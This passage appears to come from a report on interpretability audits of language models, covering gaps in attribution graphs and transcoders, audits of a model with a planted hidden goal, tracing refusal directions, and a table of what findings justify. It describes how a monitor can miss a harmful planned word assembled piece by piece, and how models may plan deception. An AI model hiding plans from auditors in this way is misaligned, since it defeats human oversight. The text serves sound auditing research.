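An auditor can also wrongly conclude that a model has no plan because no feature for one is active. A model can assemble a word piece by piece, with separate features promoting its parts, without representing the whole word until it has written it. A monitor searching for the planned word would then find nothing, even if the word is harmful.

The tools also leave gaps. Attribution graphs explain only a minority of prompts well, and they may miss planned words. The transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues trained on ordinary text alone contained very few refusal features, so the choice of training data can hide a whole class of behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations their lens can read. The chocolate habit illustrates this concern because it relied only weakly on the features for the goal.

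Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that finding no problem with their methods should reduce concern about a dangerous model only very modestly. Such a result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often a method finds problems that researchers have planted. In the audits of the hidden-goal model, even the best tool without access to training data usually failed, so finding nothing with it would be weak evidence that a model has no problem.

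### Tracing a whole action

An attribution graph explains why a model favoured one token, but auditors usually care about actions. Claude's refusals very often start with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced that token as a stand-in for the decision to refuse. But "I" also begins many helpful answers, and a hidden goal may not produce any single token that reveals it.

Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from the action itself. The auditor would first find a direction $r$ in the model's internal state that corresponds to refusing, or to making a certain suggestion. One way is to subtract the average state when the model complies from the average when it refuses. The graph would then start from $r$ instead of a token's unembedding vector. By analogy with the formula in Section 1, a feature's direct contribution to the action would be

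$$\Delta_r = a_i\,(d_i \cdot r)$$

where $d_i$ includes only what the feature has written by the layer at which the auditor measures $r$.

The result would depend on choosing the right direction. A model may not use all the information it holds, so the auditor should first steer along $r$ and check that this changes how often the model refuses. One direction may not be enough. Lindsey and colleagues found that refusal features fall into several groups, which fits other research suggesting that refusal involves a range of directions. A graph for one direction could miss reasons for refusing that act through the others.

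Hanna and Ameisen note that little past work has attempted this. The method also needs transcoders, and few exist for large open models. The method would be most useful for cases like the law school answer, where an auditor could ask why the model added unrequested advice without first identifying the word that introduced it.

### What an auditor can report

The table gives the strongest statement that each kind of finding supports, and a further test that could justify a stronger one.

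| Finding | What the auditor can report | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A feature or word readout for X is active on one prompt | The model represents something related to X | Suppress it and see whether the output changes |
| X is active in every chat but not in a comparison model | Training has probably tied X to the assistant role | Check whether any behaviour depends on it |
| Suppressing X reduces one behaviour more than suppressing random features does | X contributes to that behaviour | Look for a direct habit that produces the same output |
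| Suppressing X reduces several unlike behaviours, some of them untrained | The behaviours share a cause, which may be a goal | Block one behaviour and see whether the model finds another |
| The model's working changes to fit the user's suggested answer | The working doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer | Trace why the model attended to the suggestion |
| A "harmful request" feature is active | The model has probably recognised possible harm | Test whether it refuses, including partway through a response |
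| A word for deception appears as the model acts | The model may be noticing, considering or planning deception | Check when the word first appears, then remove it |
| No suspicious feature is active | This search found no sign of a problem | Measure how often the method finds planted problems |
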